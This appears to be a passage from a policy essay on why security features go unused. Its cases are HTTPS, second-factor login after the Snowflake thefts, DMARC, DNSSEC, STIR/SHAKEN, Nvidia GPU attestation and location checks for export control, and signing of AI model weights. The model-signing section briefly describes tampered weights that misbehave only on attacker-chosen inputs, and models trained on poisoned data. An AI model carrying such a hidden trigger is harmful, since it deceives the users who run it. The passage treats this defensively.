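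Browsers were ready for HTTPS long before sites were, which weakens the view that people were mainly waiting for others. Few small site owners dropped HTTPS after their hosts installed it, so it is hard to argue that millions of them had good reasons to refuse it. The evidence does not show how much of the rise came from removing the cost and how much from removing the need for owners to decide.

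### Devices without a public name

A pump controller cannot get a certificate from Let's Encrypt as easily as a website can. Let's Encrypt checks that the applicant controls a public name, but a controller usually has a private address such as 192.168.0.1. Thousands of networks reuse that address, so no authority can verify who owns it.

Chrome users load private sites over HTTPS less often than public ones. Thompson and colleagues report that Chrome users on Linux, who visit private sites unusually often, load 84% of pages over HTTPS, but nearly 97% if private sites are excluded. On Windows, excluding private sites raises the share from 95% to 98%.

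Some makers of home equipment avoid this problem. The German company AVM gives each of its Fritz!Box routers a name under a domain the company owns, and the router then requests its own certificate. A controller maker could do the same, but each device would need a network connection to the certificate authority, which many plants would not allow. A plant could instead run its own authority, but its operator would then take on the upkeep that Let's Encrypt removed for websites.

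### Refusing insecure sites

For years Chrome loaded pages without HTTPS and only labelled them "Not Secure". DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people overlook the label, and that it appears only after their data has crossed the network. On 21 October 2026 Google announced that Chrome now asks every user by default before opening an insecure public site.

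Google introduced Chrome's permission prompt for insecure sites in stages. It offered the setting as an option in 2022, tested it as the default for a small percentage of users, and planned to turn it on for more than a billion people with extra protection enabled before extending it to everyone. The prompt does not apply to private sites. Nearly 95% of desktop users now see no such warning in a given week, and under 1% see three or more, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026).

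The order of events fits Ozment and Schechter's account of refusal. In the example formula used earlier, the loss from refusing everyone who has not adopted is 4(1 − x), which is 2.4 when 40% of page loads are secure and 0.08 when 98% are. Blocking insecure pages in 2015 would have driven people to a rival browser, but by 2026 a browser maker could interrupt them without losing many.

Chrome lets users click through the prompt to an insecure site, but the prompt still puts pressure on sites that remain insecure. Before the change, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most insecure traffic. Thompson and colleagues reported that for many of them, the move to HTTPS was not especially hard and "simply has not received attention". This is some of the most direct evidence for inattention, although it is Google's interpretation and not a survey of the companies.

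### Second-factor login after the Snowflake thefts

A second factor is an extra proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, that protects an account when somebody steals its password. A cloud service customer can require it of its staff even if no one else adopts it.

In June 2024 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported that a criminal group had targeted at least 165 customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data. SiliconANGLE's *Mandiant finds 165 Snowflake customers were targeted in hacking campaign* (2024) lists Ticketmaster and the loan provider LendingTree among those affected. The attackers logged in with stolen passwords, including one that malware had collected in November 2020. According to Dark Reading's *Snowflake Cloud Accounts Felled by Rampant Credential Issues*, Mandiant said that none of the affected accounts required a second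 factor.

Snowflake had nearly 10,000 customers at the time, so the group targeted about 1.7% of them. Suppose requiring a second factor cost a customer $1,000 a year in staff time and would have stopped the theft. At a yearly risk of 1.7%, it would have been worth the money if a theft would cost the customer more than about $59,000. Customers could not have known the risk beforehand, but most companies with a large database of customer records would expect a theft to cost them far more than $59,000.

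By 11 June the company was developing a plan to require a second factor, according to SANS's *NewsBites* (2024). It moved in steps.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | A prompt asks users to enrol. They can dismiss it, but it returns after three days |
| October 2024 | New accounts require a second factor by default |
| May 2025 | Existing accounts begin to require it for password logins to Snowflake's own web interface |
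| October 2026 | Scheduled end of password-only logins |

Snowflake originally planned to finish phasing out single-factor password sign-ins in November 2025. Business software that connects to Snowflake, such as Microsoft's Power BI, was one obstacle, so the company exempted password logins from such tools until March 2026 (Snowflake, 2025). It later moved the final date from August to October 2026 after customers complained about the timetable's complexity, according to Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*.

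Snowflake offers access tokens, which are long secrets that replace a password, for tools that cannot handle a second factor. A token is harder to guess than a password and can expire, but a thief who copies it can use it until it expires. A customer could therefore comply with the new rule and still have connections protected only by a single secret that can be stolen.

Snowflake declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive how many of its customers used a second factor, so nobody outside the company can say how far use rose. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, published better figures for a similar change. In May 2022, 16.5% of its active users had a second factor. GitHub then began requiring one for people who contribute code, and 95% of those it asked during 2023 enrolled. Contributors are more committed than the average user, but most of the gap probably comes from the requirement,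 because contributors who refused would have lost access to their projects.

Snowflake might have required a second factor within a year or two even without the thefts, since its competitors were doing so. Amazon said in October 2023 that it would require one for its most powerful customer accounts, and Microsoft announced a similar rule for its Azure cloud in May 2024, before the Snowflake thefts became public. Google Cloud followed in November 2024. Microsoft's decision doesn't show what a company does when nothing has gone wrong, though, because in January 2024 it had disclosed an attack in which intruders entered through a test account without a second factor.

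These cases weaken the first explanation, because a second factor works for whoever adopts it and customers still left it off. They also suggest that a publicised attack is more likely to prompt a supplier to act than to prompt its customers who weren't attacked. If the news had persuaded most customers to switch the feature on, Snowflake would have had little reason to spend over two years forcing them to. The Taiwanese railway acted faster, but it had been attacked itself.

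The response to Heartbleed was similarly incomplete. This flaw, published in 2014, let attackers extract private keys from web servers and affected an estimated 24–55% of popular HTTPS sites. Mirian and colleagues cite research showing that site owners were slow to cancel and replace their certificates, and that those who replaced them often kept the same vulnerable keys. In another study they cite, owners whom researchers notified directly were 50% more likely to patch than others.

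### Mail providers that turn unsigned mail away

Email senders can use several standards to prove where a message came from. With DKIM, the sender's server signs each message. With SPF, a domain's owner lists the servers allowed to send its mail. DMARC builds on both by letting the owner publish what receiving servers should do with mail that fails these checks, from "none" (deliver it anyway) to "reject". All three existed by 2012, but many senders ignored them because receivers delivered their mail anyway.

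In February 2024, Google began requiring anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and Yahoo set similar rules. Microsoft adopted much the same rules for Outlook.com in May 2025. Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. If the two figures share a baseline, Gmail users received about 410 billion such messages a year before the rules and 140 billion after.

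This is the clearest test of the problem that Ozment and Schechter's Bob faces with unsigned mail. Businesses need to reach Gmail's users, so Google could refuse mail and leave senders to deal with the consequences. Google also tightened enforcement gradually, first returning temporary errors for some of the failing mail and later rejecting mail outright.

The senders complied within months even though their running costs had not fallen much, which weakens the view that upkeep had held them back. Their behaviour fits the view that operators weigh costs against benefits, because signing now saved them from losing customers. There were other causes too. Companies that send mail for others helped customers set up the records, and a payment-card standard began requiring phishing protection in March 2025.

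Senders did little beyond what the rule required, and Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none". EasyDMARC, a company that sells DMARC services, checked 1.8 million popular domains and found that the share with a DMARC record rose from 27% in 2023 to 48% in 2025. Only 7.7% had a policy asking receivers to reject forged mail. A domain owner with a policy of "none" gets reports about forged mail, as a plant in CISA's first stage gets alarms, but the mail may still arrive.

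### Signed by order

In July 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky disclosed a flaw that made DNS replies much easier to forge. The next month the White House's budget office ordered federal agencies to sign their domain names with DNSSEC by December 2009. Shortly after the deadline, a company checked federal domain names and found about 20% of them signed. By 2017 about 90% of the popular federal sites that a Washington think tank tested had DNSSEC.

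The same year, Taejoong Chung and colleagues found DNSSEC keys on only 0.6% of .com names. Commercial owners also knew about Kaminsky's flaw, so the order probably accounts for nearly all of the difference. Signing did not spread beyond the agencies, however, because they hold too small a share of the world's domains to push anyone else past a tipping point. The share of signed .com names stayed low.

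The order covered only signing. Chung's team found that 82% of the lookup servers they studied asked for DNSSEC data but only 12% tried to check it. The few companies that did check bore the consequences of other people's mistakes. The internet provider Comcast had just turned on checking for all its customers when NASA made an error while changing its keys in January 2012. Comcast's customers could not reach nasa.gov, and some people accused the company of blocking the site.

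That incident supports the cost explanation, since the provider that checked signatures got the blame for the signer's mistake. It also helps explain why a rule that requires only signing can produce high compliance but modest protection. If few visitors' providers checked signatures, an agency would go a long time without noticing a broken one.

### Signed phone calls

The United States tried a mandate on a larger scale with STIR/SHAKEN, a system that authenticates the number shown on an incoming call. The phone company where the call starts signs a small record with the caller's number, the number dialled and the time. It also grades its confidence, giving an "A" if it knows the customer and their right to use the number, a "B" if it knows only the customer, and a "C" if it only passed the call in from elsewhere. The receiving company checks the signature and can label or block the call.

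Congress passed the TRACED Act in December 2019, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to adopt the call-signing system on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. Smaller companies had until 2023 at the latest. Signing had barely existed before the mandate, but by 2024 about four in ten calls reached the receiving company with a signature, according to monthly counts by TransNexus, which sells call-signing software.

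Old equipment explains much of the shortfall, because a signature disappears when a call crosses a network that doesn't use internet technology. Suppose 85% of calls start out signed, pass through three handovers on the way, and keep the signature 80% of the time at each. Then

0.85 × 0.8³ = 0.44

of calls arrive signed, although most phone companies have done what the law asks. The sum resembles the one for BGPsec. The FCC proposed rules for the older networks in 2025. This is the mandate that best supports the view that nobody gains by adopting first, because a company's signature is only as useful as its neighbours' equipment allows.

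A signed call can still come from a false number. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls with an imitation of President Biden's voice and a false caller number. The signatures on the calls were valid, but the phone company Lingo Telecom had given them the top grade, A, without properly checking the customer's right to the number. The company later agreed to pay $1 million.

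YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received more than 50 billion automated calls in 2021 and again in 2024. Many of those calls are legal, and some illegal callers now use real numbers, so signatures cannot expose them. The totals are a poor measure of forged numbers, but they show no sign that the mandate reduced the nuisance that prompted it.

The FCC's power to cut companies off has been a stronger tool. Phone companies must register their plans against illegal calls, and others must refuse traffic from any company missing from the register. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the register. As with Gmail's rule, a company that fails to comply loses access to the people it wants to reach, but here a regulator makes the decision.

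### Studies that would settle the dispute

None of these cases is a controlled experiment, and only a few involve industrial equipment. A controller maker could run an experiment cheaply by shipping the same model with signing on in every other order and off in the rest, giving every buyer the same manual, and testing a year later whether each controller refused a harmless unsigned request. If the supplier explanation is right, most buyers would keep the setting they received, whereas if the cost explanation is right, many who received signing on would have turned it off.

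The experiment would not have to be large. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of sites that enforce the check in the two groups, the number of sites needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The maker would need about 140 sites in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 15%, or 33 to detect a rise from 5% to 30%. The actual numbers would be higher, because sites that one contractor set up in the same way provide less information than separate ones.

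Adding a second factor to the design would separate the effect of the default from that of upkeep, which is not possible with the web data. Half of the sites in each group could receive a service that renews certificates automatically, while the other half manage their own. If use were high wherever the service ran, even on controllers that arrived with signing off, upkeep would be the main obstacle. If use were high wherever signing arrived switched on, even without the service, the default would matter more.

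If a manufacturer won't run an experiment, researchers could study a change of default instead. When new firmware starts to ship with a check turned on, they could compare sites that bought just before the change with sites that bought just after. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, provided that buyers did not time their orders around the change.

Showing that an attack raised use requires a measurement from before it. Suppose researchers had tested 200 TETRA networks for enforced authentication before the Taiwanese false alarm and again a year later. If the share enforcing it rose from 20% to 35% among railways and from 20% to 30% among other users, the incident would have raised the railways' share by about five points beyond the general trend. Regular scans like the Aachen group's weekly ones would supply such baselines for internet-facing systems, but testing radio networks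 requires someone on site with a receiver and the operator's permission.

Finding out whether operators rejected a security feature deliberately or overlooked it requires asking them. Interviewers could ask for their written reasons, or their estimate of the yearly risk, before telling them how their own equipment is actually set. If many were surprised, as the officials behind Slovenia's police radio documents might have been, it would be much harder to argue that they had chosen not to use the feature. If most could give a risk estimate and name a cheaper substitute, regulators would have less reason to require the feature.

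## Authenticating AI chips

Companies train and run large AI systems on data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), which sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. Nvidia makes most of them, so it could change the default for much of the market, which no maker of pump controllers could do. Its recent GPUs already contain a secret key that they can use to prove their identity. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced GPUs to China, and some American lawmakers want the chips to help verify their location too.

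### How a GPU proves what it is

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs, which a remote party can check. The program that requests the statement, called the verifier, might belong to a customer who rents a GPU from a cloud company and wants to know that the machine is genuine. Nvidia documents much of its attestation system only in outline, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works on the H100, partly by intercepting traffic between the chip and its software.

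1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret identity key into the chip. Each chip has its own, and nobody can change it afterwards. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia signed its firmware. It then derives a second key, the attestation key, from its built-in secret and a measurement of the firmware, and certifies this key with the first one.
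3. The verifier sends a fresh random number as a challenge.
4. The chip writes a report that contains the challenge and 64 measurement records, mostly short fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's own root authority. It also asks an Nvidia online service whether any of them has been cancelled.
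6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for that version of the firmware and driver. One mismatch is enough to fail the chip.

As *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the chip must include the verifier's challenge in its signed report, so that nobody can replay a report from before the firmware was altered. A counterfeit chip fails because no Nvidia certificate matches its key. The verifier uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, because a tampered driver could supply a false one.

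Nvidia handles most of the tasks that make authentication expensive in a waterworks. It issues the keys, keeps the list of cancelled certificates and publishes the reference values. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that everyone who relies on the result therefore has to trust Nvidia. Attestation also does not show where a machine is, the paper adds, so a smuggled H100 in Shenzhen would pass all six steps.

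### Who turns it on

Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs can attest when they run in confidential computing mode, according to *C8s* (2026). This mode also encrypts data travelling to and from the GPU, so the cloud company's staff cannot read it. The operator has to enable the mode and then reset the GPU for it to take effect, which suggests that chips ship with it off. Much less seems to be public about attestation on accelerators from AMD, Google and Amazon.

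Enabling the mode requires pairing the GPU with a processor that offers similar protection, such as recent ones from Intel or AMD. Gu and colleagues could not run the mode across several GPUs on their eight-GPU test server, a serious limit for anyone training a large model. Newer equipment has removed some of this difficulty. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100.

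The H100 and Blackwell GPUs also differ in enforcement. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier for the H100 reports its result, and the user then chooses whether to put the GPU into its ready state. The Blackwell paper describes a GPU that releases its session keys only after the certificate chain passes, so a failed check stops the work.

Nobody seems to have published how many GPUs run in confidential mode. The nearest figure comes from Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that Nvidia offers to owners, operators and tenants of its data-centre GPUs. The customer installs a small program on each server, which gathers signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia for comparison with reference values, daily or on demand. Nvidia said in November 2026 that the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia sells millions a year, so the service probably covers at most a few per cent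 of those in use.

The number of GPUs that pass a signature check each day must be smaller still. Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of GPU but attests only the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation, so the service can list them but not check them cryptographically. Until recently, the H200 was the most advanced chip the United States would license for sale to China.

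### A thousand kilometres in ten milliseconds

Finding a chip by satellite navigation works badly, because the signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and an attacker can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Most proposals use the speed of light instead. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip returns a signed answer. If the round trip takes t milliseconds and signals travel at s kilometres per millisecond, the chip can be no farther away than

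d = s × t / 2.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km of the landmark.

A careful verifier would assume a signal speed higher than that of fibre, because a smuggler could use a faster private radio link. *AI compute governance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the limit in a vacuum as 300 km per millisecond, and radio through the air comes close to it.

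| Round trip | Farthest distance through fibre | Farthest distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose a buyer says that its GPUs are in Singapore, nearly 2,000 km from the closest part of mainland China. If a chip answers a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds, China is ruled out under either assumption, but a 20-millisecond answer does not rule it out. Ruling out China is much harder for a chip in Hanoi, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. The chip would have to answer a Hanoi landmark within 1.4 milliseconds, or 0.9 under the stricter assumption.

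The chip also needs time to sign its reply, and cables rarely run straight. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre estimate, so these delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A GPU in Singapore on a slow connection may fail the test, but one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, cannot reply to a Singapore landmark in less than 17 milliseconds on any connection. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that this matters most for users near a restricted country's border.

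The calculation locates whatever holds the key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key and use it to answer from elsewhere.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that a delay-based system with several dozen landmarks would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That would be less than $10 for each of the 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence.

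### Nvidia's software becomes compulsory for some

In December 2025, Nvidia presented its monitoring software as optional. Less than a year later, it began requiring cloud providers to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software, called Fleet Intelligence, for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls.

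EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tracking software estimates GPU locations from server data and communication delays. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not specified penalties or enforcement procedures.

The program can read data but cannot change the server's settings, so a company that wants to move its GPUs to China can remove the program first. Nvidia would then see that some chips had stopped reporting, but chips also stop reporting when they fail, sit in storage or lose their connection. If 1% of the 100,000 monitored GPUs stopped in a month for harmless reasons, somebody would have to follow up those 1,000 cases as well to find the few that mattered.

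### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which would require such checks by law, reached the House of Representatives in May 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. The Senate then included the bill in its version of the annual defence act. By November the White House had discussed it and two related bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

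Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the final defence package. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but they have passed one every year for half a century.

The bill would have the Commerce Department require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

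Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options in the draft as facility inspections, company attestations, and signals from the chips. A company attestation is a written assurance from the buyer or seller and involves no cryptography. If the department accepted these attestations, the law could take effect without any GPU answering a cryptographic challenge.

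### Whether the checks work, and what they might lead to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in technical discussions, though never in writing. Nvidia did not comment on his account when asked. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says prototypes already run on H100s and existing attestation could provide the tracking after a software update. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, also points to demonstrations on H100s.

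Nvidia's own announcement makes it hard to argue that the check is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate. A demonstration on a few GPUs doesn't show how well the check would work against a buyer trying to defeat it.

Supporters also argue that the present checks are weak. BIS has few staff for the volume of goods it oversees, and inspectors can be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an example from the Super Micro case. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had already shipped the real servers to China, so they filled the site with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The replicas would have failed a check that required each chip to sign a cryptographic challenge.

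Avellar and Grunewald rate delay checks as highly effective and not invasive, but note that they reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, which haven't been switched on yet. The checks also don't show who is using a chip. A Chinese firm can rent GPUs in a Malaysian data centre without moving them from their licensed location. The Commerce Department's remote-access rules of November 2026 address that problem separately.

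The CAIS Action Fund adds that location checks would let the United States approve more exports, because BIS would no longer have to choose between blocking honest buyers and tolerating smugglers. Buyers might then want the checks. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American firm that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, says his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. He also complains that customers who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance, and that the new rules risk "vilifying an entire region".

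In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). China had raised a similar concern a few days earlier, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions.

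A delay check that only answers a challenge is not a kill switch, as supporters rightly say, but the fear that one will lead to the other has some basis. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that helped develop the idea of delay checks, wrote in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that regulators might one day lock down chips remotely if they turned up in restricted places. Foreign buyers also have no easy way to see what an Nvidia chip can do. The Fleet Intelligence program is open source, but most of the chip's firmware is closed. When Gu and colleagues scanned the control registers of an H100 in confidential mode, 1,042 fields still returned values to the host computer, and the researchers asked Nvidia to explain what the fields were for.

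### When the buyer is the one being checked

A water company would sign its commands to keep attackers out of its own pumps. A GPU owner gains something similar from attestation, which can reveal tampered firmware, and a tenant gains more, because attestation lets them check a machine that someone else controls. Location checks mainly benefit the exporting state, while the buyer bears the installation work, the delays and the risk of a false alarm. They are an extreme case of a security feature that benefits others more than its operator, so a GPU buyer who leaves them off is usually making a sensible choice for itself.

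Smugglers also have a reason not to install authentication software, so a voluntary scheme is nearly useless for finding them. Suppose 1,000 companies buy GPUs and 20 of them divert chips. If the software is optional, and 10% of honest buyers but no smugglers install it, 902 companies lack it and 2.2% of them are smugglers. Inspectors who picked from all 1,000 companies at random would do almost as well, with a 2% chance of finding a smuggler. If the software is compulsory and 95% of honest buyers comply, only 69 companies lack it, and 29% of them are smugglers. A smuggler could install the software and remove it later, but would then have to explain why it stopped reporting.

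Even the first adopter can benefit here, since a landmark can check one GPU even if no other GPU takes part. Wide coverage still matters because smugglers can buy from whichever channel has no checks, and Nvidia's requirement names only foreign neoclouds. Avellar and Grunewald describe a diffuse network of small resellers worldwide, and a GPU that passes through one of them to a company that isn't a neocloud may never have the software installed. Nvidia also has a commercial reason not to act alone, because foreign customers might prefer a rival's untracked chips. A law that covers every American chipmaker removes the worry about losing customers to American rivals, but not to Chinese ones.

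Running costs are a smaller reason for non-use here than in industrial control, because Nvidia provides the software free and manages the keys, and the landmarks cost little. The larger burden is the paperwork and delay that Rudometkin described, which honest buyers face whatever technology the check uses.

Suppliers' choices are the main reason these features go unused. Nvidia sold GPUs with attestation keys for years but left customers to enable the mode or install the software needed to use them. Then, within months of coming under political pressure, it required one group of customers to use attestation. If Nvidia built the response to a landmark into the firmware and turned it on by default, smugglers would block it, but most owners would probably leave it on. Most small websites likewise kept HTTPS after their hosts installed it.

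To stop them, the chip would have to refuse to work without a recent location check. This is the kill switch that Nvidia and Beijing object to. It would also create the risk that plant engineers fear from expired certificates, but on a larger scale, because a failure in the landmark network or an Nvidia server could halt thousands of GPUs at companies that had done nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald propose a milder system that checks delays continuously and follows up anomalies with a video inspection or a visit. The GPUs, including any already in China, would keep working in the meantime.

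## Signing model weights

A model is only a set of files, so it can't sign for itself the way a GPU can with a secret key kept inside the chip. The largest files hold the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Developers publish weights on hosting sites, chiefly Hugging Face, for others to download and run. An attacker who got into a publisher's account could replace the files with an altered copy, which would load normally and might misbehave only on inputs the attacker had chosen. Downloading over HTTPS would not help, because the altered files would come from the genuine site.

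### From files to a signature

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a free program for signing models. It published the signing format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing, on 25 June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, and the package page for a later release of the program, *model-signing 1.1.1*, describes the signature check.

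1. The program computes a hash of every file in the model. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing one bit of a 140-gigabyte file produces a completely different one.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, so one signature covers the weights, the settings and any other files on the list.
4. The program saves the signature as a separate file next to the model. If the publisher uses the free service Sigstore, it also records the signature in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
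5. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature on the manifest, then recomputes every file's hash and compares it with the list.

A publisher can sign model weights with its own long-lived key or a company certificate. It can also use Sigstore, where it logs in through an existing account and receives a certificate that soon expires. The publisher then doesn't have to guard a secret key for years, which removes much of the upkeep that troubles water companies. A log entry shows that it signed while the certificate was still valid.

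Checking need not take long. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that hashing a model as it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas hashing it in a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53%. A 140-gigabyte model took 40.7 minutes to download in his tests, so the first method would add under three seconds and the second could add more than 20 minutes.

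### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular identity signed exactly these files, but the user still has to know which identity to expect. If someone registers an account with a name that resembles Meta's and uses it to sign a model, the signature will be valid. Signatures therefore help users tell Meta's models from a spoofed account's only if they know which account is Meta's, although OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025)|OpenSSF case study of automatic signing on Google's site Kaggle suggests that users no longer have to guess.

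A signature also does not show that the model is safe. A publisher can sign a model that it trained on poisoned data, knowingly or not, and an attacker who takes over the publisher's release process can get a valid signature on a malicious file. Something close to this happened in December 2024 to Ultralytics, a popular Python package for recognising objects in images, when attackers inserted malicious code into its releases. The project was already publishing signed records of how it built each release, which did not prevent the attack, but Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, credits them with helping responders trace what the attackers had done.

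### Counting signed models

Nobody seems to have published a 2025 or 2026 count of signed models on Hugging Face or any other large hosting site. The nearest figures are from 2023 and cover an older feature that lets users sign commits, which are individual changes to a model's files. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues found signatures on about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits from 2023, but only 296 of those signatures were valid. They could not find out why the rest failed, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys.

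Those counts probably understate signing today because they predate the OpenSSF format. Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue, according to Kliukovkin, and Kaggle's prototype signs models automatically when an author uploads them. Neither fact shows how often models are signed on the sites where most people get them.

A researcher could easily estimate roughly how many models are signed by checking for a signature file beside each of the 200 most-downloaded models. If none had one, the true rate among similar models would very likely be below 1.5%, because at that rate the chance of finding none in 200 would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%.

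No one has counted the loading tools that verify signatures either, but the available descriptions suggest that few do. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that model-loading frameworks neither block nor warn about models with known vulnerabilities, and that no mechanism ties a model's name to a verified hash. Users can partly make up for this by requesting an exact commit from Hugging Face, but they have to choose to do so.

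Kliukovkin examined KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters of servers. KServe typically downloads the model again whenever it starts another copy, and serves whatever files the storage returns. He has proposed a signature check, which the project had not adopted by July 2026. Red Hat ships a separate tool that can check a model's signature before a server loads it, but an administrator must install it and label the servers it should cover. Kliukovkin describes enforcement at the loading stage as still manual, even for publishers who sign their models.

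### Python's two attempts

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main site for sharing Python software, has tried signing twice. At first it let authors attach signatures made with PGP, the program that most of Whitten and Tygar's volunteers failed to use correctly. Authors made their own keys, and users had to find those keys somewhere else.

PyPI removed support for PGP signatures in May 2023 (PyPI, 2023). Over the previous three years, it had received about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 keys. About 30% of the keys were missing from the major public directories, and nearly half of the rest could not be meaningfully verified, so only a little over a third of the keys were useful to a careful user. A reply in the discussion thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* attributes some of the low use to PyPI's administrators, who had hinted for years that they might remove PGP. Schorlemmer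 and colleagues partly support this explanation with their finding that signing on PyPI fell after March 2018, when the site stopped displaying signatures prominently.

They compared PyPI with three other sites. The last column of the table multiplies the two before it.

| Site | Policy on signing | Items signed in 2023 | Signatures that were valid | Items with a valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
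| Maven Central (Java software) | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% | 71% |
| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI (Python software) | Discouraged, then removed in May | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face (models) | Optional | 0.06% | 23.9% | 0.015% |

Docker's tool made every signature correctly, but authors had to turn it on, and hardly any did. Nearly everyone signed under Maven's rule, but more than a quarter of the signatures were invalid, mostly because keys had expired or were missing. The comparison assumes that Java and Python programmers would behave alike under the same rules, which nobody can test directly. Still, a difference in temperament seems unlikely to explain signing rates of 97% and 1%.

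Schorlemmer and colleagues found no discernible change in signing after the SolarWinds attack was publicized in December 2020. In that attack, intruders hid malicious code in a signed update to widely used network software. They also found that, outside Maven, a package with one signed release was about 40 times as likely as the average package to have later releases signed. They read this as evidence that the main difficulty is signing for the first time. Another reason may be that authors who care enough to sign once probably still care at the next release.

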